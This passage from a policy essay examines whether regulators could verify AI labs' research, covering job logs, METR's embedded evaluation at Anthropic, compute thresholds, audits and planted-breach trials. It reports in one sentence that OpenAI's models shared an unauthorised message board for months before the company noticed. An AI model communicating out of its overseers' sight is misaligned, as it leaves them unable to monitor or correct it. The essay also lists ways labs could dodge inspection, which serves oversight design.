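A decision about gun files might not settle whether a training run is speech or conduct, a question that matters more for compute caps and waiting periods. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June 2026 export controls could have produced a ruling on access to models, but the company dropped it after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A lab's challenge to a law that directly limited training or internal use would produce the most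 useful ruling, but no lab can bring one because no such law is yet in force in the United States.

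## Whether a regulator can see what a lab is researching

Even if courts upheld a limit on research, a regulator would have to enforce it. If Congress made labs wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, for example, the regulator couldn't tell whether a lab had waited without knowing when training ended and what the staff did with the model afterwards.

### What leaves a trace

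Large-scale work is hard to hide. Chip makers and cloud companies have sales records, utilities know how much electricity a data centre uses, and a big training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Inside the lab, the software that assigns work to chips keeps job logs, which show who started each program, which chips it used and for how long.

| What the lab does | Trace it leaves | What an official still wouldn't know |
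|---|---|---|
| Buys or rents chips | Sales and cloud records | What the chips are for |
| Runs a data centre | Electricity use | How much of the work is research |
| Trains a large model | Weeks of activity in the job logs | What is new about the method |
| Runs a small experiment | One log entry among thousands | Whether the result matters |
| Changes a training method | An edit to the code | How much the edit improves the model |
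| Has an idea | Perhaps a chat message | Nearly everything |

An official outside a lab could estimate its total compute but would struggle to tell how the lab divides it, because chips draw power whether they are training a model or serving customers. An official with access to internal documents might learn the most from something like OpenAI's spreadsheet of about 300 ranked projects. But if managers knew that officials were reading it, they might describe the projects more vaguely.

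Automated research could be easier to observe than human research. An engineer can work out an idea without writing anything down, whereas an AI agent's instructions, messages and code edits all pass through computers that can record them. But somebody still has to read the records. OpenAI's models shared an unauthorised message board for months before the company found out.

### Where coding help ends and self-improvement begins

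Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says its models can't do that yet. A lawyer would have trouble with this definition because Anthropic's account of its own history contains no obvious point at which AI went beyond ordinary help. From 2023 staff copied short pieces of code out of chatbots, then coding agents began to edit whole files, and now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. A lab could also avoid a ban on "fully autonomous" development by having one employee approve each new model.

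A ban on any AI help with AI development would be too broad, since it would cover a chatbot that corrects a typing error in training code. Lorica suggests distinguishing a bounded improvement from one that improves the process for finding further improvements. An agent that fixes a bug and makes training 5% faster has made a bounded improvement, while one that rewrites the software for proposing and ranking experiments has changed the process. But faster training also frees chips for more experiments, which may lead to the next improvement, so the difference is one of degree.

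Anthropic's safety policy uses a test based on results, which avoids the need to sort tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, describes the test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company crosses a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

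A test of results is useful as a warning but is a weak basis for a penalty, because a lab could dispute both the speed and its cause. A legal ban would be easier to enforce if it listed forbidden actions, because job logs and code records can show whether a particular model launched an experiment or edited training code, though not whether an engineer typed in code that the model had suggested.

### Telling safety research from capability research

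A rule that reserves chips for safety research also has to define safety research, which is difficult. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably prevents some accidents and also makes the model a better product. Hacking challenges that a safety team builds to measure how dangerous a model is can also be used to train a model to hack better, and the job logs for testing and training might look much the same.

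The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. A lab could also use such agents to make models more capable. A ban on automated AI research without a safety exemption would have stopped the experiment, but an exemption would require someone to check what the agents did next.

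An official could judge a project by its purpose or by its effect. Researchers can misstate their purpose, and often nobody knows the effect until the project is over.

The AI Futures Project's publication requirement is meant to make this judgment less important, since a lab would have to share any disguised capability research with its competitors. The incentive is sensible, but its strength depends on how much the lab publishes and how soon.

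A paper can announce a result without giving enough detail for anyone to use it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that researchers at AI companies read their rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how those rivals handle practical problems, but that these documents are rarely detailed enough to be as helpful as they could be. A lab could therefore publish a paper with little detail and keep most of its advantage. Regulators could require enough detail for an outside team to reproduce the result. An auditor could check this without deciding whether the work was really about safety.

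The timing of publication is a harder problem. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that published after six months might already have gained its advantage from the result. If it published immediately, any capability result disguised as safety research would reach every competitor, including those in China, and a rule meant to slow AI development would speed it up. Publication would therefore deter a lab from cheating for its own advantage, but would do harm whenever a lab cheated anyway. This is a reason to start with a small safety share, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

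### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what outsiders can learn inside a lab. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which included measurements from pre-training and from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

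METR's access was limited because Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

METR's main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It dated each unreleased model from when most employees could use it. After October 2025 the scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

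This range would make it hard to apply a law that took effect when speed doubled, because officials could defend estimates of 1.9 or 2.9 and the lab's lawyers could defend 1.1 or 1.4. METR itself judged the speed to be about twice the old rate, but it relied on evidence it could not publish, and not all of its staff agreed.

The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than its speed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 but called this very uncertain. One researcher told METR that people now run some experiments they used to skip, when ideas took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

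In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it has reason to distrust such answers. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was speeding them up. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions.

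Still, the 12-fold figure doesn't contradict the estimate of a doubling. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of the lab's methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, making researchers *s* times faster speeds up discovery by a factor of only √*s*. For *s* = 12 that is about 3.5, somewhat more than Cotra's calculation requires, but the excess could be offset by discoveries getting harder to make. The assumptions are rough, but the calculation shows how a large increase in researchers' speed can produce a much smaller increase in the company's overall progress.

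Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the acceleration. The Institute for Progress reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Mowshowitz points out that if only public models are counted, a single jump when Anthropic released its Mythos models could explain the scores. The continuing acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

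### What an embedded evaluator can establish

An embedded evaluator is good at checking a lab's statements against its records. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In a confidential version of its Risk Report, which Brinsa describes, the company gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR read both versions and calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

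Dates and quantities are the easiest facts for an evaluator with full access to check. The evaluator could tell when a model finished training, who used it and roughly how many chips a project took. That is most of what a regulator needs to know to enforce a waiting period or a compute cap. Judging why researchers chose a project, or what would have happened without AI, takes interpretation, and two honest evaluators could disagree.

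An evaluator also can't easily prove that nothing is missing. Anthropic had invited METR and had no rule to break, so it had much less reason to hide anything than a lab facing a fine would have. A lab that wanted to cheat could decline an awkward request, move an experiment to a contractor's chips, or discuss it only in person.

Cotra objects to treating evaluators as inspectors for a different reason. She thinks labs' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outsiders should first produce much more evidence of their own and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and a lab would find it harder to hire a friendly evaluator. This is a good argument about whether a model is safe, but it applies less to a rule such as a 90-day wait, because whether a lab used the model for research during the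 wait is a yes-or-no question.

METR has become more independent as its agreements with Anthropic have changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

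Under these terms, METR controlled its conclusions, while the evidence remained under Anthropic's control. The redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, two of the things a regulator would most want to know. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

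A regulator could avoid much of this problem by receiving the full evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it. A permanent system would need a law that guaranteed the evaluator's access and let the evaluator report to an agency without the lab's consent.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who funds it and who chooses it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from labs, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work and chose whom to invite. METR has still publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice in 2026. Another evaluator might be less willing to do so, especially if labs could choose among competitors. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which has independent standards and a long record of studying how products fail.

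Labs also reasonably worry about trade secrets. An evaluator who worked in several labs would know what each was planning and would be an attractive target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses. Anthropic now gives METR's embedded staff company hardware and a workspace, which makes it easier to keep secrets inside the building. Using a separate team for each lab would reduce the risk further but would make it harder to compare labs.

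### Compute thresholds

A training compute threshold applies legal duties to a model once its training takes more than a set number of calculations. Legislators like the measure because it is objective, a lab can estimate it before training starts, and officials can check it afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that a threshold also exempts most small companies and universities. More compute generally makes a model more capable, so the number is a rough indicator of risk.

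METR found that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. An agency that watched only the size of training runs could have missed the most important change in the company's research.

One reason is that better methods let a lab do more with the same compute. The law journal article cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train would take a sixteenth as many three years later, or about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. If AI made methods improve 2.5 times as fast, the same sixteenfold gain would take a little over 14 months, so a fixed threshold would go out of date sooner as automated research sped up.

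Compute thresholds also miss small experiments. A lab could run 1,000 experiments of 10²³ calculations each, using 10²⁶ in total, with each experiment at only a hundredth of the European threshold. There is no agreed way to count training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and post-training. The EU's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, but it adds up the compute behind one model rather than a lab's whole research programme.

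*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that an expert panel adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given performance level with less compute. This would keep pace with better methods, but each reduction would bring in smaller developers and still miss small experiments. The law journal article recommends using a threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny. For research, it would make more sense to apply that filter to companies. Any lab that had trained one model above the threshold would have to admit evaluators, who could then examine its small experiments too.

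### Whistleblowers, audits and verification hardware

Whistleblowers can provide information that isn't in the logs. For example, an employee may know that a "safety" project exists mainly to improve the model's coding. Whistleblowers are most useful when the rule is clear enough for an engineer to recognise a breach. California protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks, and the Institute for Progress wants Congress to pass whistleblower protections for AI. Automation could make whistleblowing less reliable, because if agents run most experiments, fewer people will see enough to report anything.

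Auditors could compare a lab's job logs with the number of chips it has. A lab with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours available each week. If its logs accounted for only 15.9 million, the missing 0.9 million would slightly exceed the whole allowance for capability research under a 5% limit. Broken or idle chips might explain the gap, so auditors would need separate measurements of how busy the chips were. They would also have to check samples of the code, since a log records whatever name the engineer gave the job.

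Verification hardware would reduce the need to trust a lab's own records. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to pause large training runs, describe chips that enforce a ceiling on calculations and chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes. The Institute for Progress proposes a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, shared test facilities and one fully verifiable data centre.

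| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | A project's real purpose; hidden work | Usable now, with patchy legal protection |
| Embedded evaluators | Dates, model use, and whether public claims match private records | In use at Anthropic by agreement |
| Audits of compute logs | How a lab divides its chips | Logs exist, but there are no common categories or general duty to open them |
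| Chip registries | Who holds which chips, and where | Sales records exist; a global registry is only a proposal |
| Verification hardware | Total calculations, or whether a run stays under a ceiling | Mostly research and prototypes |

Even with perfect monitoring hardware, an official could not see why a lab ran a program. The hardware would be most useful for enforcing a cap on total research compute or a complete pause, and least useful for enforcing a rule that exempts safety research.

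### What a trial would have to show

Governments could test these methods before relying on them. In a realistic trial, a few people at a lab would secretly plant breaches for the evaluators to find. They might use a new model for research during a waiting period, split one large run into many small ones, or label a capability project as safety work. The evaluators would not know how many breaches there were, if any.

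The trial would need enough planted breaches to estimate the detection rate precisely. If evaluators found 18 out of 20, the observed rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 99%. Evaluators would also have to avoid falsely accusing researchers, since a lab that runs thousands of experiments a week could be overwhelmed by false alarms.

When a regulator enforces a waiting period, an evaluator's speed matters as much as its accuracy. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, about as long as the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes. An evaluator that took that long to discover that a lab had started early could provide evidence for a fine but couldn't prevent the breach. To enforce the wait, evaluators would have to find a violation within days, and they would probably need automatic alerts from the job logs to do so.

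Two teams should also independently sort the same projects into safety and capability research. If they disagreed about 45 of 300 projects, it would be unclear how a compute allocation rule applied to 15% of the projects, which could account for more than 15% of the compute if they were large. A second team could also review the full evidence behind a redacted report to see whether it reached the same conclusions. The trial should include at least one lab that did not volunteer, because labs that volunteer may be the ones that least need inspection.
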